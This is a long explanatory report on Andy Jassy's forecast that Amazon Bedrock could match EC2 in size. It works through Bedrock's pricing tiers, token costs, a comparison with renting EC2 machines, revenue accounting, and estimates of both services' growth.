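# Andy Jassy's forecast that Amazon Bedrock could become as large as EC2

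## What Jassy predicted, and what Bedrock and EC2 are

On 29 October 2026 Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, said that Amazon Bedrock could become as large as Amazon EC2. Both are services of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. EC2, short for Elastic Compute Cloud, rents computers to customers and charges them for the time they use. It opened in 2006 and has long been the mainstay of AWS. Bedrock, which AWS announced in 2023, runs AI models from Amazon and other companies for customers who want to build those models into their own products.

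Jassy made the forecast on Amazon's quarterly earnings call with investors and analysts. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, reported for the trade publication CRN that Bedrock could reach EC2's size as companies adopt several AI models and try to avoid lock-in, which happens when a customer has built so much around one supplier that leaving is too expensive. Millward quoted much of the argument but paraphrased the comparison with EC2. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of the same call, presented the comparison as one about Bedrock's long-term potential and also worded it as a possibility. Neither account gives a year by which Bedrock might reach that size.

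Jassy's Bedrock forecast has no deadline or dollar figure, unlike other forecasts he made that day. In the results release, Amazon (2026) quoted him projecting that AWS's revenue would grow by more than 40% in 2027 and again in 2028, and suggesting that Amazon might have two businesses with a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years. On the call, according to 鲍, he named AWS as one of them. Dave Fildes, who runs investor relations at Amazon, opened the call with the usual warning that management's comments were forward-looking and that results could differ materially. Because Jassy said "could" and gave no date, the Bedrock forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong. If Bedrock were still a fraction of EC2's size in 2032, he could say that the long run had not yet arrived. The forecast still shows investors what scale management has in mind for Bedrock, in a year when Amazon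 is spending about $220 billion on data centers, chips and other equipment.

Jassy came closest to giving a timetable in a podcast interview with the venture capital firm a16z. 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026), published four days before the call, reports that he expects nearly all existing business applications to make deep use of AI models in five to seven years. That forecast is about AI use in general, and it could come true even if companies bought all their models somewhere other than Bedrock.

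### EC2 as a yardstick

Before EC2, a start-up that wanted to put an application on the internet first had to buy servers, rent data center space for them and wire everything together. Furrier (2026), in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, recalls that EC2 let developers get computing power through a software interface without owning the machines. They request a computer of a certain size, and the charges stop when they shut it down. They normally rent a virtual machine, a share of a physical computer that programs can use as if it were a whole computer. The Stack's *Matt Garman* quotes Jeff Barr of AWS, who introduced the idea in 2006 by writing that applications run on a "virtual CPU", the CPU being a computer's main processor. Matt Garman, who helped develop EC2, is now the chief executive of AWS.

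EC2 is hard to match for several reasons. It is a general service that can run a web shop, a payroll system or a weather simulation, whereas Bedrock is for AI models and the tools around them. EC2 has also had twenty years to collect customers, and it is still growing. According to 鲍, Jassy said on the October 2026 call that revenue from ordinary computing was rising at its fastest rate in years. In 2025 Jassy's phrase was "as big a business", which most naturally means annual revenue, but he did not say whether Bedrock had to match EC2 as it is today or as it will be in the long run. Comparisons of two businesses usually take both at the same date. On that reading, the revenue Bedrock needs for parity (the point at which its annual revenue equals EC2's) rises as EC2 grows.

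EC2 also sells computing for AI. In its October 2025 results release, Amazon announced new EC2 machines with Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, meant for training and running the largest AI models. A company's spending adds to EC2's revenue if it rents one of these machines to run a model, and to Bedrock's if it sends the same work there. The AI boom is therefore increasing EC2's revenue as well as Bedrock's, which raises the level Bedrock would have to reach to match EC2.

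### Bedrock, and four terms needed to follow the argument

An online shoe shop might use an AI system to answer customers who ask where their parcels are. The system relies on a *model*, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to read a question and compose a reply, instead of following rules written by hand. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI trained the model beforehand, at great expense. *Inference* is the use of the trained model to produce an answer. If 2,000 customers ask on a Monday, the shop needs inference 2,000 times.

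Sellers measure this work in *tokens*. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The shop usually pays for the tokens that go into the model (the customer's question and the order record that the shop attaches) as well as those that come out. If each exchange takes 500 tokens, 2,000 exchanges a day use a million tokens, or 30 million in a 30-day month. At an invented price of $2 per million tokens, the month's bill is $60.

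That $60 multiplied by twelve is $720, the shop's *run rate*, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year. A run rate is a quick way to describe the size of something that changes fast, but it can mislead. If the month was December, a busy month for parcels, $720 is too high. If the shop is doubling its sales every few months, $720 is much too low. Amazon does the same calculation with quarters. AWS took in $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and four times that is the $184 billion run rate in the company's release.

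By Amazon's account, all of AWS had a run rate of $58 million three years after its launch, while AWS's AI business passed $15 billion, nearly 260 times as much, in the first three years of what the company calls the AI wave. The comparison somewhat favors the AI business, which started with a very large number of existing customers, while early AWS had to persuade new customers to rent computers from a company known for selling books. The $15 billion also includes revenue from outside Bedrock, such as from AI training. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that Bedrock would need twenty years to reach EC2's size because EC2 took that long.

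Without Bedrock, the shoe shop could buy inference directly from a model's developer, or it could rent machines from EC2 and run a freely available model on them, which would mean hiring people who know how. With Bedrock, it sends each question to AWS through one interface and names the model that should answer, and AWS looks after the machines. If a better or cheaper model appears, the shop can switch to it after testing that the replies are still good.

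Amazon has promoted Bedrock's choice of models from the start. On the October 2023 results call, Jassy said that the only certainty was "a high rate of change" (Fortune, 2023). Fortune noted that Microsoft did not then give business customers the same freedom to switch models. Amazon disclosed no revenue for Bedrock at the time. By October 2026 the service offered more than a hundred models, according to Ruba Borno, who is in charge of AWS's sales partners (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*). Recent additions include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, CRN's report on the previous quarter, put the number of customers at hundreds of thousands, with more joining in the latest six months than in the first two years.

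CRN describes Bedrock as a platform for building AI applications. Amazon's release calls it "AWS's inference service", which better explains the comparison with EC2. A developer in 2006 could order computing power when needed and use it as a building block. Furrier, who interviewed Garman in late 2026, describes AWS as trying to make inference the same kind of building block. If most software comes to use a model, as most software now uses a rented computer, inference could plausibly be as big a business as computer rental.

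Bedrock's boundaries are somewhat unclear. Under the Bedrock name, Amazon sells AgentCore, a set of tools for running AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps, calling models and other software as they go). It has also begun to offer Bedrock Managed Agents, which uses OpenAI's technology. Because Amazon chooses which products carry the Bedrock name, it partly determines how large Bedrock is.

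### The same forecast a year earlier

Jassy had said nearly the same thing on 30 October 2025, on Amazon's third-quarter earnings call. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* quotes him as saying that Amazon was building Bedrock to be "the biggest inference engine in the world" and believed that "in the long run" it "could be as big a business for AWS as EC2". The Stack quotes Garman using the same last ten words that day. Two executives would not choose identical wording by accident, so the company must have prepared the line. It is therefore a piece of marketing, but also a better guide to Amazon's planning than an improvised answer to an analyst would be.

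Some reports at the time made the forecast sound firmer than it was. Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022* quotes Jassy as saying that Bedrock "will be" as big a business as EC2. CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* says it will explain why Bedrock "will become as big as Amazon EC2". The transcript is more trustworthy here, because Garman's parallel statement has "could" and Constellation Research's quotations contain other errors that look like mishearings. One has Jassy saying that agents have been "harder to build than shipping", where the transcript has "harder to build than it should be". Constellation Research also attaches the words "Starting with Trainium3" to the sentence about Bedrock, as though the ambition began with a particular chip. In the transcript, those words end the previous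 sentence, which is about when more customers would be able to use Amazon's chips.

Jassy nonetheless made the 2025 forecast while discussing Trainium, Amazon's own chip for training and running AI models. Just before turning to Bedrock, he described a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips on which Anthropic was building and running its Claude models, and said that Trainium2 was fully subscribed. Right after comparing Bedrock with EC2, he added that most of the tokens in Bedrock already ran on Trainium, a point that Garman repeated. His reasoning, as far as he explained it, was about supply. Amazon was building a very large inference system on its own chips.

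Jassy saw a precedent for this in EC2. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, he wrote that Intel processors once ran virtually all the work on EC2, but that AWS introduced its own processor, Graviton, in 2018, and 98% of the thousand largest EC2 customers now use it. He expects the same shift in AI chips. In his account, EC2 is therefore both a benchmark for Bedrock's size and a model for how it will develop, including Amazon's replacement of its suppliers' hardware with its own.

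By October 2026 the emphasis had moved to demand. Millward reports that Jassy's main reason was that most customers will use several models, often within one application, and will want a place to access them all without giving up security or the ability to switch. Borno had made the same case to Haranas two and a half weeks before the call. Jassy had already praised Bedrock's selection of models in 2025, and he still counted Amazon's chips as a structural cost advantage in 2026.

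One likely reason for the shift is that Bedrock had come closer to offering every leading model in one place, which made it much easier to argue that customers want this. In October 2025, the OpenAI models that Amazon listed among Bedrock's additions were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. A year later, the list included OpenAI's GPT-6 models alongside Anthropic's best.

Jassy's forecast is not more probable because he repeated it. The second time, he had another year of results, including a nearly seventeenfold rise in the tokens that Bedrock handled, but in the accounts of Millward and 鲍 he neither brought the date closer nor said "will". His restraint may reflect legal caution more than whether his beliefs had changed.

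### What has to happen

For Bedrock to catch EC2, its revenue has to grow faster than EC2's for years, from a much smaller base, while EC2 also benefits from AI. Customers have to want several models and buy them through Amazon rather than directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In remarks Amazon published after the second quarter, Jassy told investors that customers prefer to run inference close to the applications and data they already keep in AWS, which would help Bedrock if that is right. Agents have to move from trials into everyday work, because an agent uses a model many times where a person would ask once. The price of inference also has to fall sharply. Jassy told a16z that it is still "an order of magnitude too expensive", or roughly ten times too much, as quoted in English by 凤凰网, and he looks to Amazon's own chips to bring it down. For revenue to rise in the meantime, usage must grow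 faster than the price falls. AWS must also have the data centers and chips to serve this usage, and the money to pay for them, while Jassy expects demand to exceed its capacity through 2027.

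## How Bedrock runs a model and charges for it

When a customer asks the online shoe shop where a parcel is, the shop's software sends the question to AWS and gets an answer within seconds. AWS does several jobs in that time, and the shop pays separately for some of them.

### The path of a request

The software sends its request to an internet address that contains the name of an AWS region, a group of data centers in one area. *GPT-5.6 Sol*, AWS's documentation for one of OpenAI's models, uses us-east-1, in Northern Virginia, as its example. The request includes the model's name and the text, and may also include a service tier, which affects how fast the answer comes and what it costs. If the shop leaves out the tier, it gets Standard.

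AWS then checks the identity of the employee or program making the request, because the shop's administrator decides which identities may use which models. Each account also has a quota, which Barking Iguana, a study guide for developers, explains as a limit on the requests and tokens the account can send to a model each minute. If the shop exceeds it, AWS rejects the request and the software has to try again. According to AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost*, the Standard, Priority and Flex tiers share one quota. A shop that pays extra for Priority therefore gets faster service but cannot send more tokens.

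The shop can also have AWS filter the model's input and output. Guardrails, Bedrock's set of content filters, can block an abusive message before it reaches the model or remove a home address from the reply. AWS charges for most of these filters, though filtering out a list of forbidden words is free. *Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's price list for the service, lists the filter for harmful text at $0.15 per thousand "text units". Each unit covers up to 1,000 characters, so a message of 5,600 characters counts as six.

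Next, AWS must find a machine with room for the request. The customer can insist on one region, allow any region in the same part of the world, or let AWS send the request anywhere. For example, on one of the two addresses for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's name must begin with "us.", which lets AWS choose among its American regions. Keeping requests within a region or area costs about 10% more than letting AWS send them anywhere, according to the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol on Amazon Bedrock Has Had Its Price Reduced*. A bank that must keep its data in the country pays that premium on every token. AWS probably charges less for unrestricted requests because it can run one continent's daytime requests on machines that would otherwise sit idle overnight on another.

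The model processes a request in two phases, which *AWS re:Invent 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes in an account of Amazon's newest chips. In *prefill*, the model reads the whole prompt and builds a working memory of the conversation. In *decode*, it writes the answer one token at a time. It can read many tokens at once, but each token it writes depends on the ones before, so writing takes more machine time per token. This is the main reason output tokens cost more than input tokens, typically three to six times as much on Bedrock.

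AWS also gives a discount for repeated text, because it can save the model's working memory of that text and use it again. This is called *prompt caching*. If the shop attaches the same returns policy to every question, reusing the saved memory of the policy lets the machine skip most of the reading.

Bedrock sends the answer back through any filters to the shop, along with a note of the tier that served it. AWS records the call in its activity log, but a customer who wants a copy of the questions and answers has to turn on a separate log. AWS adds the tokens to the monthly bill. According to HKU SPACE's *Introducing granular cost attribution for Amazon Bedrock*, a copy of an AWS post, the detailed bill lists the user or program behind each charge. But many companies send all their employees' requests through one shared program. The bill then lists only that program, so the finance department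 can't tell who spent the money.

### Six ways to pay

Bedrock customers can pay more for speed or certainty, or less if they are willing to wait. Discounts and premiums vary by model. The percentages below apply to most open-weight models on AWS's price list, and the batch discount also covers some models from Anthropic and Amazon.

| Way of paying | Price | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
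| Standard | List price per token | No commitment; speed varies with demand |
| Priority | 75% above list price | A place ahead of other requests |
| Flex | 50% below list price | An answer when AWS has room |
| Batch | 50% below list price | Answers to a whole file of requests, some time later |
| Reserved | Fixed monthly price for a number of tokens per minute | Guaranteed capacity for one or three months |
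| Provisioned Throughput | Price per hour | Capacity set aside for one model |

The same token from the same model can cost three and a half times as much on the Priority tier as on the Flex tier. AWS promised up to 25% faster output on Priority for most models that have it in *Amazon Bedrock introduces Priority and Flex inference service tiers* (2025). Flex is for jobs where nobody is waiting, such as summarizing old documents. According to AWS's *Capacity and Performance*, AWS may turn away Flex requests at busy times, and the tier has no service-level agreement, a contractual promise about availability.

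Reserved capacity is closer to renting a machine, because the customer pays whether or not it uses the tokens. Requests beyond the reserved amount go to the Standard tier at the usual price, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025). AWS aims for 99.5% availability, which allows about three and a half hours of downtime a month. Provisioned Throughput, an older arrangement, is expensive for light users. Cohere's Command model costs $49.50 an hour with no commitment and $23.77 with a six-month one.

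### What changed at re:Invent

At its annual re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026, AWS announced several changes, including Bedrock Gateway, which lets a company give each user, team or application a budget in dollars. *AWS re:Invent* (Goldstuck, 2026) reports that Bedrock checks the budget before a request reaches the model, and can send a warning or stop the spending when the budget runs out. Administrators can see each user's spending within minutes. *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026) gives the example of a research team with a higher limit than accountants.

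Garman told the conference that customers had paused promising agent projects because they could not be confident about costs. If he is right, a spending limit could raise Bedrock's revenue, since a company that knows its largest possible bill is more likely to go ahead. Garman was selling the spending limit, though, and he did not say how many projects customers had paused.

AWS also introduced smart routing, which estimates how hard each request is and picks a suitable model. An agent might use an expensive model to find the cause of a software fault and a cheap one to make routine changes. EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026) reports savings of up to 50% compared with always using the strongest model. So far, only customers that AWS admits to a preview can use smart routing. A customer that saved the full 50% would have to double its use of Bedrock for AWS to earn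 the same revenue from it.

Amazon also set a low price for its own new model, Ergo. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes the company as joining a race to sell far cheaper AI to businesses. Ergo is open-weight, and on Bedrock it costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026). Two days after the launch, MapleHill Labs found nine companies selling access to Ergo, the cheapest at 10% below Bedrock's price (*Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). Amazon has yet to announce a price for Turbo, a preview mode that makes Ergo write more than five times as fast, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026).

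### A worked bill

On the Standard tier, the basic formula is

**cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price**

Caching splits the input into three parts. On AWS's price list, saving text to the cache usually costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of that price. With caching, the formula becomes

**cost = (new input + 1.25 × saved input + 0.1 × reused input) × input price + output tokens × output price**

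Suppose the shoe shop still answers 2,000 questions a day, or 60,000 in a 30-day month. Each question and its order record together take 400 tokens. The shop now also attaches its 2,000-token delivery and returns policy to each question, and the model replies in 100 tokens. That makes 144 million input tokens and 6 million output tokens a month.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the predecessor of Sonnet 5.5, has had a list price of $3 for input and $15 for output since September 2026. The shop would pay $432 for input and $90 for output, or $522 in total. With Ergo, it would pay $144 for input and $18 for output, or $162 in total.

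Most of that money pays for reading the same policy 60,000 times. Suppose the shop turns on caching, and the saved copy expires often enough that AWS has to save it again 100 times a day. Over a month, AWS then writes 6 million policy tokens to the cache and reads 114 million from it.

| Monthly cost | Claude Sonnet 5 | Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| New input (24 million tokens) | $72.00 | $24.00 |
| Policy, saved to the cache (6 million) | $22.50 | $7.50 |
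| Policy, reused (114 million) | $34.20 | $3.42 |
| Output (6 million) | $90.00 | $18.00 |
| **Total with caching** | **$218.70** | **$52.92** |
| Total without caching | $522.00 | $162.00 |

The table assumes that saving text for reuse with Ergo costs the usual 1.25 times the input price. Ergo's price for reused text is unusually low, at 3% of the input price. Caching cuts the Claude bill by 58% and the Ergo bill by about two thirds, so small extras become a larger share of the total. If the shop filters every question and reply for harmful text, at one text unit each, it pays another $18, as much as it pays for all of Ergo's answers.

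The price of a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and some models need many more than others to finish the same job. In its launch post for Ergo, Amazon (2026) reported that a task in its own software-engineering test cost an average of $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Amazon used its Bedrock prices, Ergo must have used at least 470,000 tokens per task. Ergo scored 65.4 on that test, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, so a company that chose Ergo for its price might spend some of the savings on correcting mistakes.

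### The same job on a rented EC2 machine

The shop could instead run its own model on EC2. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B is a convenient example because it fits on a single Nvidia H200, a powerful AI chip. It is much weaker than Ergo or Claude, but it can answer questions about parcels.

The prices here are approximate. Atonement Licensing (2026) lists Llama 3.3 70B on Bedrock at $0.72 per million tokens, for both input and output, in early 2026. *The cheapest way to run RTX 5090 and H200 inference without AWS*, a comparison of several suppliers by the developer yukixing6-star, puts the rent for an H200 chip on EC2 at $5 to $6.50 an hour. Renting one continuously for 30 days therefore costs between $3,600 and $4,680, however little it is used.

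How much work a chip can do depends on how fast each user wants the answer. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured this in *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar*. At 53 tokens per second for each user, it put the cost on an H200 at $0.11 per million tokens, assuming the chip costs its owner $1.22 an hour to run. Dividing the hourly cost by the cost per million tokens gives about 11 million tokens an hour, or 8 billion a month.

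| Tokens per month | Bedrock | One H200 on EC2 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million (the shoe shop) | $108 | $3,600–$4,680 |
| 1 billion | $720 | $3,600–$4,680 |
| 5 billion | $3,600 | $3,600–$4,680 |
| 6.5 billion | $4,680 | $3,600–$4,680 |
| 8 billion (chip fully busy) | $5,760 | $3,600–$4,680 |

For the shop, Bedrock is more than thirty times cheaper. The two services cost the same at between 5 billion and 6.5 billion tokens a month, which would keep the EC2 chip busy 63% to 81% of the time. Few businesses have such steady demand. Turning the machine off at night lowers the rent, but the chip still has to be just as busy during the remaining hours to match Bedrock's price. Bedrock can charge a light user so little because it fills the gaps between that user's requests with other customers' work.

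The comparison also leaves out the cost of engineers to maintain the machine and of spare capacity for a breakdown or a sale weekend. Including these would favor Bedrock. Other adjustments would favor renting. The benchmark had the chip read and write equal numbers of tokens, whereas the shop's work is 96% reading, so one chip could probably handle more than 8 billion of its tokens a month. A long-term EC2 contract would also lower the rent. But a chip handles fewer tokens in total when each answer has to come faster. At 91 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis's figures imply fewer than 4 billion tokens a month, and the rented chip would then cost more than Bedrock even if it were never idle.

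Renting chips is harder to justify for large models. Ergo needs a server with eight chips, which would cost roughly $29,000 to $37,000 a month at the same rents. Gupta reports a test in which running Ergo privately cost about twice Bedrock's price. Spheron (2026) calculated that Mistral Large 3 costs $0.70 per million tokens on Bedrock and about $1.57 on eight rented H200s. Spheron rents out AI chips, so it had a commercial interest in the opposite result. Its own rate in early December was $3.35 an hour per chip, well below the estimates for AWS.

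Companies can also upload their own version of an open-weight model to Bedrock, and AWS runs it and charges by the minute. A model the size of Llama 3.1 70B costs about $27 an hour while it is in use. After five minutes without a request, the company pays only a small storage fee. This is cheaper than running a chip that costs $5 an hour all month if the company needs the model for less than about 130 hours that month.

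Customers can't run Claude or GPT-6 on EC2, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't let them download those models. Customers can therefore choose between Bedrock and EC2 only for open-weight models, and the largest and steadiest users have the most reason to pick EC2. When one of them moves from Bedrock to EC2, Bedrock shrinks and EC2 grows, which widens the gap between the two services.

### Who gets the money

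Amazon keeps the whole price if the shop uses Ergo, since Amazon made the model and runs the machines, but Anthropic gets a share if the shop uses Claude.

The developer also seems to decide the price. When the GPT-5.6 models arrived on Bedrock, AWS matched OpenAI's own rates, according to HKU SPACE's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna are now generally available*, another copy of an AWS post. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) records that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026 and that Bedrock's price fell by the same amount that day. Three weeks later, Bedrock matched OpenAI's price cut for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AWS guaranteed the new price only until 21 November, according to its *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). AWS could presumably charge more than OpenAI, but customers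 would then have a good reason to buy from OpenAI directly. OpenAI's decision to cut Luna's price meant that customers had to use five times as many tokens for Bedrock's sales of that model to stay level.

How AWS divides the money with Anthropic or OpenAI is harder to establish. The price list shows only what the customer pays, and Amazon's October 2026 results give a single revenue figure for all of AWS. Neither document shows the developers' shares, or whether Amazon books the full price of a Claude or GPT request as revenue or only the part it keeps.

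Under US accounting rules, companies can't simply choose the more flattering method. A seller that controls a product or service before the customer gets it books the full price (*gross*), while one that only arranges the sale for somebody else books its own share (*net*). On its shopping website, Amazon books the full price of a toaster it sells from its own stock, but only its fees when an independent merchant sells one.

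When a customer sends a request to Claude on Bedrock, AWS runs the model on its own machines and sends the bill, which suggests that AWS controls the service and should book the full price as revenue. But Anthropic made the model and appears to set the price, which suggests the opposite. The answer would depend on the contracts, and Amazon might not treat every developer the same way.

In a hypothetical sale, a customer buys $100 of tokens, AWS owes the model's developer $70, and running the model costs AWS $20.

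| | Full price booked | Only Amazon's share booked |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock's revenue | $100 | $30 |
| Payment to the developer, as a cost | $70 | none |
| Cost of running the model | $20 | $20 |
| Profit | $10 | $10 |
| Customer spending needed for $100 of revenue | $100 | $333 |

Amazon earns $10 either way, but Bedrock's revenue is more than three times as large if Amazon counts the full price. If the developer's share were $40, Bedrock's revenue would be $100 counting the full price and $60 counting only Amazon's share. This choice affects EC2 much less, because AWS mostly rents out its own machines and books the whole rent. If Amazon books only its share, Bedrock's customers would have to spend far more than EC2's for Bedrock to match EC2's revenue. Each dollar spent on Ergo would then add more to Bedrock's revenue than a dollar spent on Claude.

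Amazon also has an interest in Anthropic's sales because it owns part of the company. In the third quarter of 2025, its investments in Anthropic added $9.5 billion to its pre-tax profit, but such gains are separate from AWS's revenue and would not make Bedrock larger. Amazon says in the October 2026 release that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier. This figure doesn't settle the accounting question, because a customer who buys $100 of Claude has spent $100 under either method.

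## How large the two services are and how fast Bedrock would have to grow

Amazon doesn't break down AWS's revenue by service in its October 2026 results, so comparing Bedrock with EC2 requires estimating the revenue of both from executives' remarks about AI revenue and the work of outside analysts. The estimates are too rough to predict the year Bedrock would match EC2, but they show how fast it would have to grow.

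### AWS's growth and the part that comes from AI

When Jassy first made the Bedrock forecast, AWS was growing at 20.2%, according to MarketBeat. Growth has risen in every quarter since, and revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 39.3% higher than a year earlier. In MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Jassy calls it very unusual for so large a business to grow so fast.

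| Quarter | AWS revenue | Growth over a year | Amazon's figures for Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $33.0 billion | 20.2% | – |
| Q4 2025 | $35.6 billion | 24% | Spending up 60% on the previous quarter |
| Q1 2026 | $37.6 billion | 28% | Spending up 170% on the previous quarter; more tokens than in all earlier years combined |
| Q2 2026 | $42.2 billion | 36.7% | Spending higher than in all earlier quarters combined |
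| Q3 2026 | $46.0 billion | 39.3% | Tokens up nearly 17-fold over a year; Fortune 500 spending up nearly 7-fold |

The 24% comes from Amazon's results for the fourth quarter of 2025. The second-quarter revenue and growth come from StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the July call. The two revenue figures for 2025 are calculated from the increases Amazon reported later.

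AWS's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from 12% in the second quarter to 8.9% in the third, a figure 鲍 also gives. Growth of 8.9% every quarter compounds to about 41% a year, so Jassy's projection of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 assumes that AWS can keep up its latest pace for two more years. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported in April that Jassy thought AWS would be growing even faster if it had enough capacity.

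Jassy divides AWS into AI and everything else, which he calls *core*. AI's run rate was more than $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $25 billion in the second. AWS's total run rate rose by about $18 billion between those quarters, so AI accounted for roughly half of the increase, though it started as a tenth of AWS. Core's run rate rose 6%, from about $135 billion to $144 billion, which is 27% a year if that pace continues. Because Amazon gave only minimums for AI, these differences could be wrong by several billion dollars.

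### The size of Bedrock

According to Millward, Jassy described Bedrock on the October call as the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history, which implies a run rate of at least $2 billion.

Bedrock's run rate can't be larger than AWS's AI revenue. Jassy said on the same call that inference accounts for "well over" half of that revenue, and in his 2026 shareholder letter he called Bedrock the primary inference service of AWS. If AI revenue is still $25 billion, inference is 60% to 75% of it, and "primary" means Bedrock has at least half of the inference, then Bedrock's run rate is between $7.5 billion and $19 billion. The top of that range is probably too low, since AI revenue has almost certainly grown since the second quarter.

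SemiAnalysis's *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 27 May 2026) gives a more precise estimate of Bedrock's run rate, $5.5 billion. It also estimates that Bedrock's share of AWS's AI revenue rose from 9% in the first quarter of 2025 to 37% a year later. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying financial model to subscribers, so outsiders can check only parts of it. But 37% of $15 billion is $5.55 billion, which suggests that SemiAnalysis took the $15 billion total from Amazon and estimated Bedrock's share itself.

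The same analysts forecast that Bedrock's share of AI revenue would reach 53% in the second quarter. Amazon later said AI revenue for that quarter was above $25 billion, and 53% of $25 billion is about $13 billion.

Amazon's growth figures provide a partly independent check on the $13 billion. A run rate of $5.5 billion means about $1.4 billion of revenue in the first quarter. Given quarterly increases of 170% and 60%, revenue was about $0.5 billion in the quarter before and $0.3 billion in the one before that, which brings the total for the three quarters to about $2.2 billion. Customers spent more in the second quarter of 2026 than in all earlier quarters combined, so Bedrock's revenue for that quarter would be above $2.2 billion, or $8.8 billion a year. That makes $10 billion a cautious estimate of Bedrock's current size, and $13 billion or more is quite possible.

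This check assumes that customers' spending and Amazon's revenue grow at the same rate, which may not be true. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic books the full value of Claude sales through its cloud partners and counts the partners' cuts as expenses. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also interpret Bedrock's public terms to mean that Anthropic is the seller, while AWS earns a fee for the machines and a share of the sale. If so, AWS probably books only its part of what customers pay for Claude, and Bedrock's revenue is smaller than its customers' spending. The two would still grow at the same rate if AWS's part stayed a constant percentage of that spending. But the analysts understand that Amazon's deal with Anthropic includes extra payments above certain levels of use, so the percentage could change as sales grow.

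### The size of EC2

Amazon discloses even less about EC2. Its run rate must be smaller than AWS's $184 billion, which also includes storage, databases, Bedrock and many other services. Some well-known services account for very little of that total. Jassy said on the October call that Lambda, which runs customers' code without requiring them to rent a particular machine, had recently passed a run rate of $1 billion, or about half a percent of AWS's.

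Assuming EC2 accounts for 30% to 60% of AWS, its run rate is between $55 billion and $110 billion. The calculations below use $80 billion, or 43% of AWS, and then show how much a different figure would change the results.

Jassy's division of AWS into AI and core doesn't separate Bedrock from EC2, because Amazon may well count the rent for EC2's AI machines as AI revenue. SemiAnalysis estimates that 63% of AWS's AI revenue in the first quarter came from outside Bedrock, or about $9.5 billion a year, much of it probably from rented machines. Subtracting AI revenue from AWS's total to estimate EC2's revenue would therefore leave out part of EC2. Amazon's chip business, which has a run rate of more than $25 billion, also overlaps with both services, so adding Amazon's disclosed figures together would count some revenue two or three times.

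### How fast Bedrock has been growing

Amazon used a different measure of Bedrock's growth in each quarter of 2026. In April it compared spending with the previous quarter, and in July with all previous quarters combined. In October it reported a year's growth in spending by Fortune 500 companies. All three measures show very fast growth, but because they differ, it is hard to tell whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

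Some of these figures can be linked. For every $100 customers spent on Bedrock in the third quarter of 2025, they spent $160 in the fourth quarter and $432 in the first quarter of 2026, for a total of $692. Fortune (2026) reported in August that customers spent more in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters since the 2023 launch combined, so second-quarter spending must have been more than $692 on this scale. That is at least 60% more than in the first quarter and almost seven times as much as in the third quarter of 2025.

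Spending by all customers had therefore grown about as much in nine months as Fortune 500 spending grew in a year. Unless total spending fell in the third quarter, start-ups and other smaller companies probably increased their spending faster than the Fortune 500. Jassy said in April that almost 80% of the Fortune 100 already used Bedrock, so it has few new customers left to find among the very largest companies, and most of its growth there has to come from heavier use.

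There may be a lot of room for heavier use. Futurum Research's *Amazon Q2 2026* (2026) describes AI labs and fast-growing AI companies as buying large blocks of AWS computing, while most large companies have yet to use inference broadly in their everyday systems. Jassy told investors in July that these large companies were at a very early stage. If they follow the AI companies, Bedrock could keep growing fast for years.

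Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's IPO prospectus, that the company's very fast growth slowed in the third quarter, the most recent one, though he expects it to pick up again in the fourth. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believed in May that at least 80% to 90% of Bedrock's customers used Anthropic's models. A slowdown at Anthropic would therefore probably slow Bedrock too, unless Bedrock's new OpenAI models made up the difference.

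### Falling revenue per token

If Fortune 500 companies were typical of all customers, the increases in spending and tokens would mean that spending per token fell by about 59% over the year:

**1 − 7/17 = 0.59**

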